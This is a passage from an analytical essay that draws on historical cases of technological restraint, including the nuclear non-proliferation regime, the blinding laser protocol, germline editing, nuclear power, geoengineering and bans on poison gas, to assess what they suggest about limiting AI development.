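Iran had not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty by late November 2026, but its politicians were moving towards withdrawal. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving, according to Diao and Shadati (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Later that month a member of parliament announced that withdrawal bills had been registered and that deputies were willing to pass them, Tserkovny (2026) reported in the Russian magazine Profile. Countries must give three months' notice before leaving the treaty.

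The attacks surely set back Iran's programme, but without inspectors nobody outside the country can be confident by how much. They also gave Iranian officials a reason to think that the treaty does not protect its members. Ukraine's experience supports a similar conclusion, because Russia invaded despite the security assurances Ukraine received when it gave up its Soviet warheads.

If Iran built a bomb, the share of exploring states that never acquired one would fall only from 68% to 65%, and the share of launched programmes that stopped short of a bomb from 41% to 35%. The real effect could be much larger, because Iran's neighbours might then want bombs too. A base rate treats each country's decision as independent, but these decisions are clearly connected.

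Restraint on the spread of nuclear weapons has held for twenty years, and the number of states that possess them is, for now, the same as it was after North Korea's first test in 2006. But restraint on the size of arsenals has been weakening.

### What researchers on AI take from this history

Many people who propose rules for AI borrow from nuclear history. OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA. Critics reply that the two technologies are too different. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for example, argues that AI development is far harder to control because it is spread across tens of firms and countries.

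Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She searched academic databases and the web for papers and reports in English, then followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear technology, strategy or institutions. She left out works that mentioned the comparison without studying a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations.

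The works Hatz reviewed draw on different parts of nuclear history. Some cover the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control the bomb. Others use ideas about deterrence, or treat the IAEA and arms control treaties as models for international agreements. A newer group covers how governments regulate the safety of nuclear power stations.

Their authors are well aware of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons:

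- AI is software, while a bomb needs physical material that inspectors can find and measure.
- AI is improving much faster, and its future is less certain.
- Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start.
- AI has uses across the whole economy, while a nuclear weapon has one purpose.
- Governments do not agree about the risks of AI as they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima.

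Hatz argues that such differences don't make the comparison useless, because researchers seldom try to copy a nuclear policy. Some borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power deters the others from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their AI facilities. Others use the history to show that radical proposals can be taken seriously. The American government offered to put its most powerful weapon under international control, though on conditions that its rival would not accept.

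Hatz claims that people can learn from an analogy because of the differences between the two cases. IAEA inspectors can account for uranium because it is a physical substance with a known use. Nobody can account for software this way, so an agency that copied the IAEA's methods would probably fail. Some researchers infer that inspectors should instead track the chips used to train AI. They reached this useful idea by asking why a nuclear policy worked and finding that AI lacked the necessary condition.

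This defence seems right, within limits, but Hatz's method was likely to support it because someone who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach about AI would be unlikely to write a work that met her criteria. Her review also doesn't test whether the lessons are correct. Toby Ord, one of the researchers she covers, points out that history offers no direct way to see what would have happened otherwise.

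The defence also doesn't extend to base rates, which hold for AI only if the reasons countries gave up the bomb also apply to AI. If they gave it up mainly because an ally offered protection, the 68% figure applies to AI only where a country or company could rely on someone else's system instead of building its own.

Researchers who compare AI to nuclear weapons still have to choose a period. Hatz notes that earlier works tended to study the 1940s, while more recent ones often look at the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later arms control. The choice affects how hopeful the lesson is. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union was determined to catch up, and an ambitious plan for international control failed. By 1968 the two countries could destroy each other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews,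 think this shared vulnerability made the treaty possible. They think the major powers are unlikely to reach a similar agreement on AI until they see a common interest in restraint.

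## Blinding lasers and human germline editing: what exactly was held back

Governments built the nuclear bomb before they tried to limit it. People agreed to hold back on blinding lasers and human germline editing before either practice had spread, so campaigners for limits on AI like to cite them. In both cases, though, people gave up one use of a technology and kept improving the technology itself.

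### How governments came to ban blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A laser can also burn the retina from far away and permanently blind a person. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland drafted a resolution against blinding lasers for an international Red Cross conference. Most governments took little notice because they thought such weapons were science fiction.

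The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held a series of expert meetings. Campaigners had almost no victims to point to, so they invoked the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, as the ICRC did in its 1994 pamphlet *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*. Campaigners also argued that doctors could not treat a burnt retina, and that no state still blinded people as a punishment, although many still used the death penalty.

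The weapons already existed by then. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that the United States had sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War without using them, and that American military laboratories were working on at least six other laser weapons. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) listed Britain, China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia and Ukraine as other countries doing research. Early that year, manufacturers advertised two lasers that could be used against people. The advertisements helped the campaign because officials could no longer treat the problem as distant.

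The United States opposed a ban on blinding lasers until shortly before the treaty conference. In January 1995 its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, as Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports. American military lawyers also thought that blinding enemy soldiers on purpose was legal. Later that year the defence secretary, William Perry, reversed the policy, and the Pentagon cancelled its research programme. Delegates in Vienna adopted the ban on 13 October 1995 as a protocol to a convention on conventional weapons, and it came into force on 30 July 1998.

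### What the protocol bans and what it leaves legal

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bars its members from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and from transferring them to anyone. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of sight that leaves a person with less than 20/200 vision, a common threshold for legal blindness.

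The ban still allows armies to use lasers to find ranges, guide weapons and destroy cameras, and to use *dazzlers*, which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight. Blinding a soldier as a side effect of a legitimate use does not break the ban, though armies must take all feasible precautions against such injuries. The definition covers only lasers designed to blind people looking with the naked eye or through glasses or contact lenses, so it excludes one designed to blind someone through binoculars, which concentrate the light. The protocol also does not forbid governments from developing, making or storing blinding lasers, and it provides for no inspections.

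The protocol therefore restrains harmful use and, through its rule on transfers, wide adoption. It does not directly restrain invention or the building of a usable weapon. Some governments also chose to stop development, as the Pentagon did.

Compliance has been good, as far as anyone can tell. The United Nations counts 109 parties to the protocol, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States. By late 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed that any army had used a laser built to blind people since the protocol was adopted. The protocol does not ban dazzling, and armed forces do point other lasers at each other. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese forces in Djibouti of shining a laser that slightly injured the eyes of two American aircrew, which China denied. The Philippine coast guard said in 2023 that a laser from a Chinese ship had temporarily blinded some of its crew, and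 in November 2025 Britain accused a Russian ship of aiming lasers at its pilots.

People often describe the protocol as a ban that came before the weapon's first use. In 1998 the ICRC announced that it was the first time since 1868 that a weapon had been outlawed before reaching the battlefield (Acronym Institute, *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998). Yet Ratnasabapathy reports that the ICRC also counted as one of the first known victims an American soldier who was blinded during the Gulf War by a flash from an Iraqi bunker while he was looking through a rangefinder. His injury doesn't prove that Iraq had a blinding weapon, because magnifying optics can make an ordinary military laser much more dangerous to the eye.

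### Why the ban has held

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, write that the ban on blinding lasers has "worked remarkably well to date". They attribute this to governments giving up little of military value and knowing exactly what they were giving up. Armies don't need to blind enemy soldiers if they can shoot or dazzle them. A ban on lasers designed to blind permanently is also easier to follow than a requirement to use lasers humanely, since each side knows what it expects of the other.

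The negotiations support the point about military value. Matheson complained that a ban would interfere with other lasers, and the final text protected nearly all of them. Still, the American army had paid for several programmes, so at least some officers must have thought the weapons worth having. Blinding lasers were also close to large-scale production before the ban, according to an ICRC statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, but nobody can now find out how useful they would have been.

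The line between dazzling and blinding is also less clear physically than on paper. Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends on its power, the distance and how long the beam stays on the eye, and a dazzler designed for use at several hundred metres may do permanent damage at ten. The protocol deals with this by banning lasers designed to blind. That works while few governments want to cheat. If blinding lasers won battles, some governments would probably build them and call them dazzlers, and no inspector would have the right to check.

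### Other bans made before a weapon was in use

Governments have seldom tried to ban a weapon before armies had used it much, and two earlier attempts had very different results.

In 1868 Russia called a conference in St Petersburg about a new bullet that exploded inside the body. Nineteen states agreed not to use it against one another. Britain insisted on limiting the ban to wars between those states, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonial wars. In the 1890s British factories in India began making the dum-dum bullet, which caused similar wounds by expanding instead of exploding. Delegates at a peace conference in The Hague banned expanding bullets in 1899, partly because rival governments expected the ban to hurt Britain most. Britain accepted it in 1907.

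The same 1899 conference placed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Balloons were inaccurate, and delegates expected better aircraft soon. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed it. Britain had refused to ratify the original ban but now wanted to extend it, because aircraft threatened its naval advantage. An Italian airman dropped bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, and all the main powers had bombed cities by the end of the First World War. Lawyers drafted new rules in 1923, but governments never adopted them.

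Counting blinding lasers, two of three early bans have largely held. Laplace's rule of succession would then give the next one a 60% chance of holding. Including the 1899 declaration against gas shells, an early ban that failed, lowers the estimate to 50%. Adding the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which no country is known to have broken, raises it to 57%. These figures stay close to 50% mainly because the sample is tiny, and we can infer very little about AI from them.

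The ban on bombing from balloons lasted only until governments learned how useful aircraft could be. Explosive bullets and blinding lasers never became that useful. For any proposed early ban on some kind of AI, it therefore matters whether governments would still want the ban after the technology's military value became obvious. Britain's change of mind about aircraft suggests that some might. A country that expects to lose a race for a weapon has a good reason to support a ban, and the weapon's power may add to that reason.

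A failed ban can still help shape later rules. Lawyers reused ideas from the early rules on bombing, and governments agreed on detailed rules for air attacks in 1977. But that was 78 years after the first ban and long after the bombing of Dresden and Tokyo. If any later rule were enough to count a failed ban as a success, hardly any ban would be a failure.

### Editing genes that descendants inherit

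*Germline editing* means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos in a way that a person's descendants can inherit. Most gene editing in medicine changes cells that patients don't pass on to their children. Since 2023, for example, American doctors have been able to treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood stem cells.

Scientists worked out in 2012 how to use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and Chinese researchers reported using it on human embryos in 2015. The report caused alarm even though the embryos could not have developed into babies. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington issued a non-binding statement that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in pregnancies until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use. They supported further laboratory research.

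In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) recounts. He said in January 2026 that the three children were healthy, but according to Zimmer (2026) nobody has evaluated them independently.

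He Jiankui's experiment can be used to argue that restraint works or that it fails. One scientist with a modest laboratory ignored a request from the leaders of his field, who learned of the experiment too late to stop him. But other scientists condemned him, China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021, and nobody else is known to have produced an edited baby in the eight years since his announcement. His punishment may well have discouraged others from doing the same.

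### The laws and their gaps

In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions. No country has a law that explicitly permits the practice, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). Many countries have laws that are unclear or don't address the practice.

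South Africa is one of them. Its health research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. Legal scholars disagree about whether an existing ban on reproductive cloning also covers heritable editing. Experts at a national meeting in October 2026 did not decide whether the country should allow it.

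The American restriction is weaker than a permanent ban because it lapses unless Congress renews it every year. For about a decade, Congress has added a rider to the yearly spending bill, a short clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials with edited embryos. No trial can legally start without the FDA, so the clause works as a ban while it is in force. In 2019 the chairman of a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill and restored it after colleagues objected, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clause is also in the spending bill for 2027, which passed the House in June 2026.

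### Better tools and new companies

The technical case for waiting was strong in 2020. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. The repair went wrong in about half of them, and some of those embryos lost an entire chromosome.

By June 2026 the same laboratory had much better results. The team altered two genes, one linked to cholesterol and the other to blood production, using *base editing*, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. It found none of the extensive damage it had seen before. Some embryos were still *mosaics*, meaning that only some of their cells carried the edit. Doctors can't rule this out by testing, because checking every cell would destroy the embryo. Egli said the method was not ready for clinics.

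The Columbia team did not start any pregnancies, so it kept to the rule that the 2015 summit proposed. Some scientists had thought there was a stricter rule. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that Alexis Komor, a pioneer of base editing, said the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement". People who disagree about what the rule is can also disagree about whether scientists are still holding back.

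The US government does not pay for research on human embryos. Nucleus Genomics, which sells genetic screening of embryos, will support the next stage of Egli's work. The company's advertisements in the New York subway have told people to "have your best baby". The refusal of public money was meant as restraint, but it has left the research partly dependent on a business that hopes to sell the results.

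Other companies want to edit embryos themselves. In August 2025, NPR (2025) described the start-up Manhattan Project as the first to announce that it planned to make gene-edited babies. It later took the name Manhattan Genomics and closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, immediately started another company, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethical oversight. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company was testing its technology on cells in New York in September. *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, from the campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, reports that Tie has suggested state "right to try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, could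 offer a way round the federal limits.

Some firms are looking abroad. Preventive, whose investors include the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has reportedly considered experimenting in the United Arab Emirates. A founder of Bootstrap Bio, which advertises the prospect of more intelligent children, has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Max Berry, a founder of another company, told a 2025 meeting in California that someone with enough money could probably implant edited embryos overseas within one to two years.

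Three gene and cell therapy organisations think that is far too soon. In May 2025 they called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They also wanted governments to strengthen their bans and to keep equipment and materials from anyone trying to evade them. They repeated the call in November, after news reports about the start-ups (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) made the case again in August 2026, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. In October two bioethicists asked for enforceable international rules (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026).

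The call for a moratorium has no legal force, and its supporters have interests of their own. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Hunt runs, represents companies that treat genetic disease after birth. A scandal over edited babies could damage those companies, and successful embryo editing could take some of their patients. An industry can therefore have commercial reasons to support restraint by others, though this doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

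### What waiting has cost

So far, people who want healthy children have lost little by waiting. Couples who risk passing on a serious disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose one without it. If the parents each carry one copy of the cystic fibrosis mutation, for example, about three quarters of their embryos will be free of the disease. Editing would help mainly when every embryo is certain to inherit the condition. Researchers who analyzed 19 single-gene disorders estimated in 2019 that this is true of fewer than a dozen American births a year, and they thought even that figure was probably too high.

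The need is greater elsewhere. In 2020 a group of national science academies estimated that up to 200 couples in India would certainly pass on beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands of couples in the same position with sickle cell disease. These couples bear most of the burden of holding back germline editing, unless they adopt or use donated eggs or sperm, and few of them had any part in the decision.

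Berry agrees that editing has little to offer against disease and concludes that its real purpose is enhancement. He told the California meeting that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. If editing could produce them, many parents would feel they were giving up far more by holding back. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects parents to feel pressure to edit their children because others are doing it, even if they dislike the idea. But intelligence depends on upbringing and a great many genes, and Egli thinks his method might make up to five edits in one embryo. The restraint of the past decade has therefore not yet been tested by demand for an enhancement that works.

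| | Blinding lasers | Germline editing |
|---|---|---|
| What people held back | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind permanently | Starting pregnancies with edited embryos |
| What they kept doing | Using dazzlers, rangefinders and other military lasers | Editing embryos in laboratories and treating patients with gene editing |
| How long restraint had lasted by December 2026 | 31 years since governments adopted the protocol | 11 years since the summit statement |
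| Known breaches | None confirmed | One scientist, three children |
| Cost to those who refrained | Probably small, since armies had other weapons | Small for most couples, large for a few |
| Did the technology improve? | Yes. Armies can now shoot down drones with lasers. | Yes. Base editing does much less damage than early CRISPR. |

### What the two cases can support about AI

Both cases refute the claim that people never hold back a feasible use of a technology. They also suggest that the limit on AI with the best precedent would be a ban on one well-defined use that most people find repellent and few need. Scharre and Lamberth similarly think governments probably can't ban all military AI, because the technology has so many civilian uses, but might agree to limits on particular applications.

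Neither case shows that governments could stop companies from developing more capable AI. The draft treaty on superintelligence that cites the blinding laser protocol would limit the training of AI systems. The protocol itself lets governments develop the weapon and only forbids them to use it. A blinding laser harms nobody while it is in storage, and an edited embryo has no descendants if it stays in a dish. But if a sufficiently capable AI could do serious damage while its developers were still testing it, a ban on its use would not prevent that damage.

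Germline editing is the closer precedent for a pause. The 2015 summit asked scientists to wait until the technique was safe and the public had agreed to it. If doctors begin editing embryos in 2040, after both conditions are met, the restraint will have succeeded, though a forecaster who checks only whether the technology arrived would record a failure. Many people who want to pause AI also want time to make it safe. But laboratory research on germline editing can meet only the safety condition. As editing gets safer, the most widely accepted reason for waiting gets weaker, even if the public hasn't agreed.

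Occasional violations also do less damage to the rules on blinding lasers and germline editing than they might to a rule on AI. He Jiankui's experiment may have harmed three children, but it didn't alter anyone else's genes. A rule that one scientist breaks in a decade still prevents nearly all the harm that germline editing could do. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a rule on AI broken just as rarely would have failed.

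A forecaster who adds these cases to a reference class should give them different weights. Blinding lasers have a long record, but the governments that gave them up were under little pressure to keep them, so the case is weak evidence of how governments would behave if the forbidden weapon were valuable. Germline editing has a shorter record, and commercial pressure on it began in earnest only in 2025. If companies find a way to sell edited embryos, in the United States or somewhere with looser rules, the next few years will be a much better test than the last eleven of whether people can hold back something profitable.

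## What separates technologies that were held back from those that spread

Armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, and most couples have so far lost little by going without embryo editing. If people hold back only the technologies they can easily do without, these cases are a poor guide to AI, which its developers expect to be enormously valuable.

### The substitutes argument

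Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, use this reasoning to set nuclear power aside. They think it was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power work about as well for nearly the same price. They discount human cloning because it would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage.

If the founders' rule is right, people have never permanently held back a technology that offered its adopters quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that the rule can't be proven wrong if the founders judge a technology's usefulness by whether people built it.

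The rule becomes testable if someone scores a technology's usefulness before anyone knows whether people will hold it back. A scorer could use forecasts from the time, the price of the best alternative, or how much backers were willing to invest.

Nuclear power would have scored very highly. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, planned for a thousand plants by 2000, according to Faster, Please!'s *The axis of US decline*. In 1973 the agency lowered its forecast but still expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s.

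Such scores can be badly wrong. The commission had strong reasons to exaggerate, and experts also underrate new technologies. At the 1899 peace conference, many delegates thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts. A scorer could reduce the error by checking how much people use the technology in places that did not restrict it. France, for example, gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

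Anyone scoring how replaceable a technology is also has to specify a date, because people can create substitutes. Coal had few cheap alternatives before governments spent decades subsidising wind and solar power. A technology that looks irreplaceable in one decade may be easy to give up in the next, partly because people chose to fund an alternative.

### What Americans gave up with nuclear power

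Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for cases in which restraint was expensive. His study of nuclear power in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes how local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s and then built national organisations. These never defeated nuclear power in national politics, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American companies have completed only two reactors started after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

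To estimate the cost, Heninger assumes that under better rules nuclear electricity would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than electricity from coal. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. If a fifth of that, 800 million megawatt-hours, had come from reactors instead of coal plants, they would have saved $16 billion a year, or about 4% of what they spend on electricity. The switch would also have had larger benefits that don't appear on electricity bills. Each year it would have prevented about $30 billion of climate damage and some 20,000 deaths, since coal kills about 25 people for every million megawatt-hours, mainly through air pollution.

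If the reactors had replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would have been close to zero, but the switch would still have prevented about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage a year. The $20 gap is uncertain because it relies partly on the assumption that American builders could match South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter of American costs. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton, in *New Nuclear Responsibility*, put more of the blame on construction delays, cost overruns, safety concerns and long-lived waste. The two explanations overlap, since a rule that changes halfway through construction causes delays. Heninger isn't sure whether anyone meant the rules to stop new plants.

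Whether coal counts as a substitute for nuclear power depends on whose losses we count. When reactors became too expensive, a power company lost little, because it could burn coal and sell much the same electricity at a similar price. People living downwind had to breathe the pollution, so coal was not a substitute for them. Mechanize's founders are therefore right about the companies, but society as a whole gave up a great deal.

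Restraint also affects how useful a technology looks later. Construction normally gets cheaper as builders gain practice, and AI Impacts notes that this was true of nuclear plants until about 1970. After that, builders built too few plants to keep learning. Today's construction costs are therefore partly a result of the restrictions, and judging nuclear power by those costs can make it seem that Americans gave up little by restricting it. Drago's complaint about judging usefulness afterwards applies here even if the person judging is honest.

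Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power more openly. Italian voters rejected it in a referendum in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later pro-nuclear government estimated that the exit had cost more than €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011. In Germany, a study that Heninger cites found that closing half the country's reactors cost $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year, while saving about $0.2 billion a year by avoiding waste and the risk of accidents. The existence of substitutes can explain why Italy and Germany were able to refuse nuclear power. Italy, for example, imports electricity from France. But substitutes can't explain why only France embraced nuclear power, because all three governments could buy the same reactors and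 fuels.

American restraint on nuclear power is weakening. Technology companies are among the main backers of a nuclear revival to power data centres, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). Washington Examiner's *Nuclear energy revival fueled by growing embrace by the Left* (2026) reports that liberal Democrats and environmentalists, who once led the protests against nuclear power, now champion it. Jamison (2026), in *America’s AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, attributes the companies' interest to fast-rising demand for electricity. The substitutes argument predicts this interest, because coal and gas are worse substitutes when electricity is scarce. Even so, the change came more than forty years after companies stopped starting new plants.

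### Challenge trials and geoengineering

In a *challenge trial*, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary trial, they have to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease by chance. Nobody ran a challenge trial of a Covid-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in ordinary trials.

Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study which found that early challenge trials would have brought forward the licensing of vaccines by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. Both estimates equal 720,000 years of life per month, so they differ only in how much time the trials would have saved. Eight months may be optimistic, because researchers first have to find a dose of the virus that infects volunteers without making them very ill. A team in London began doing this in March 2021, three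 months after Britain had started vaccinating.

Ordinary trials could replace challenge trials, but they were slow at a time when every month mattered. The restraint was also only partial. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes challenge trials as standard practice for testing vaccines against malaria, dengue and yellow fever. Covid-19 was different because it was new and sometimes deadly. Rosenheck's *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (2022) traces the three main attempts to set up such trials in 2020 and 2021. She judges that the risks to healthy volunteers were not low, although the benefits could have been immense.

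The people who could have allowed the trials had little to gain from them. As AI Impacts points out, regulators are blamed if something they approve goes badly, but get little credit if it goes well and almost no blame for a delay. Vaccine makers might not have earned much more by selling a month or two earlier. A company that infected volunteers without permission could have lost its standing in medicine altogether.

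Geoengineering is the most extreme of the three cases, judging by its estimated costs and benefits. The version scientists discuss most involves spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger's geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Cutting emissions fast enough to have the same effect would cost far more, so geoengineering has no cheap substitute.

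Opponents of geoengineering worked mainly by preventing research. Until 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. Then the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than fifty a year. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult. One team planned to release a few kilograms of material from a balloon over northern Sweden in the summer of 2021. According to AEI's *The Promise of Geoengineering*, it gave up after opposition from campaigners, including Greta Thunberg and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Heninger found no outdoor experiments under way in March 2023, though an American start-up had already released a couple of balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without monitoring their effects. Without experiments, governments don't know how large the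 risks are, and that uncertainty is now their best reason not to go ahead.

But the trillions in benefits would be spread across the whole world. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year after costs. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company would roughly break even. A country that cooled the planet would also cool it for its rivals, so it would gain no advantage over them. Most of the benefit is also decades away, which makes it easier to wait.

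| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Nearest substitute | Who would have gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | $16 billion and 20,000 lives a year, if it had replaced coal | Coal and gas | People who breathe polluted air |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | 720,000 years of life for each month saved | Ordinary trials, which took longer | People not yet vaccinated |
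| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Cutting emissions, at much higher cost | Nearly every country, whether or not it paid |

If "useful" means useful to society, all three cases contradict the claim that people hold back only what they don't need. But they are consistent with the most careful version of the claim from Mechanize's founders, which concerns advantages to those who adopt a technology. In each case, the people who could have gone ahead would have kept only a small part of the benefit.

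That version is an ordinary claim about incentives, and it gives less support to the idea that the future is already determined. Governments influence who profits from a technology through taxes, subsidies, patents and liability for damage. If restraint depends on how much the builders stand to gain, a government that wants restraint can try to reduce that gain.

### Heninger on stopping one industry

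No American nuclear plant begun after 1978 started up until 2023, because regulators made new plants uneconomic. The rest of the economy kept growing. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 about this coming gap. That person might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state.

Heninger is replying to people who think a long ban on AI would require tyranny or lead to disaster. One of them was Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize. Barnett argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state, but by Heninger's account he also thought ordinary regulation might hold back AI research for about fifty years. The Mechanize essay, published two years later, also allows for delay but includes no estimate of its length.

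Heninger also thinks that rules in one country can stop progress everywhere. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and if regulation breaks up one of these clusters, it rarely forms again abroad. Once a technology exists, other countries can copy it fairly easily, so preventing an invention is easier than stopping its spread. His evidence is that countries building reactors today still use types developed before 1970, and that Russia and China approved Covid-19 vaccines sooner than Western countries but produced less effective ones.

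The reactor evidence is weaker than it looks because power companies may stay with old types they trust, and because the pause was mostly American. France, South Korea and China kept building after American companies had stopped. Heninger's narrower point, that a country can stifle one industry without wrecking the others, is well supported. He writes that bans take a concerted effort and sometimes succeed against technologies that sound frightening, and that most of the global pauses he knows of have lasted about fifty years.

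### Desirability and feasibility

Restraint should be harder with weapons, because a country that gives one up may lose a war to a country that doesn't. Scharre and Lamberth explain the success or failure of past attempts to control weapons by how desirable and feasible control was.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that governments find control desirable when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. Horror can mean cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing or a threat to political stability. Control is feasible when governments can draw a clear line, keep to it in practice and check that others do the same, and it is easier when only a few countries need to agree. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor and accept that most successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective. To that extent they agree with Mechanize's founders. But they add that if military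 value were all that mattered, many more armies would use poison gas, because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, unable to see, breathe or aim properly.

Gas is a useful case because armies used it heavily in the First World War and hardly at all on the battlefields of the Second. An 1899 ban covered only gas delivered by projectiles, so the German government said releasing chlorine from canisters in 1915 had broken no rule. By the end of the war armies had fired 66 million gas shells, yet gas caused less than 1% of the deaths. A 1925 treaty banned the use of gas altogether. In the Second World War all the major powers had large stocks, and each knew that using gas would bring retaliation without winning the war. Japan did use it against China, which had none.

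Submarines could not easily follow the law of the sea, which required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to make sure the crew was safe. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for another crew. German captains mostly obeyed the rule in 1914. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on submarines that seemed hostile, and in January 1917 Germany announced that it would sink ships without warning. Governments restated the rule in 1930 and 1936, but it failed again. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

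Britain and Germany also began the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities. Each told its crews to hit only military targets, but many of these were in or near towns, and bombers could not aim accurately. On the night of 24 August 1940, several German crews got lost and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and both sides then attacked cities deliberately.

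| | Poison gas | Sinking merchant ships without warning | Bombing cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Modest once troops had masks | High | Much lower than its supporters expected |
| The line | "No gas", from 1925 | Warn first and save the crew | Hit only military targets |
| Could forces keep to it? | Yes, commanders could leave gas in storage | Hardly, without risking the submarine | Hardly, with the bombers of 1940 |
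| Could the enemy see a breach? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not whether it was deliberate |
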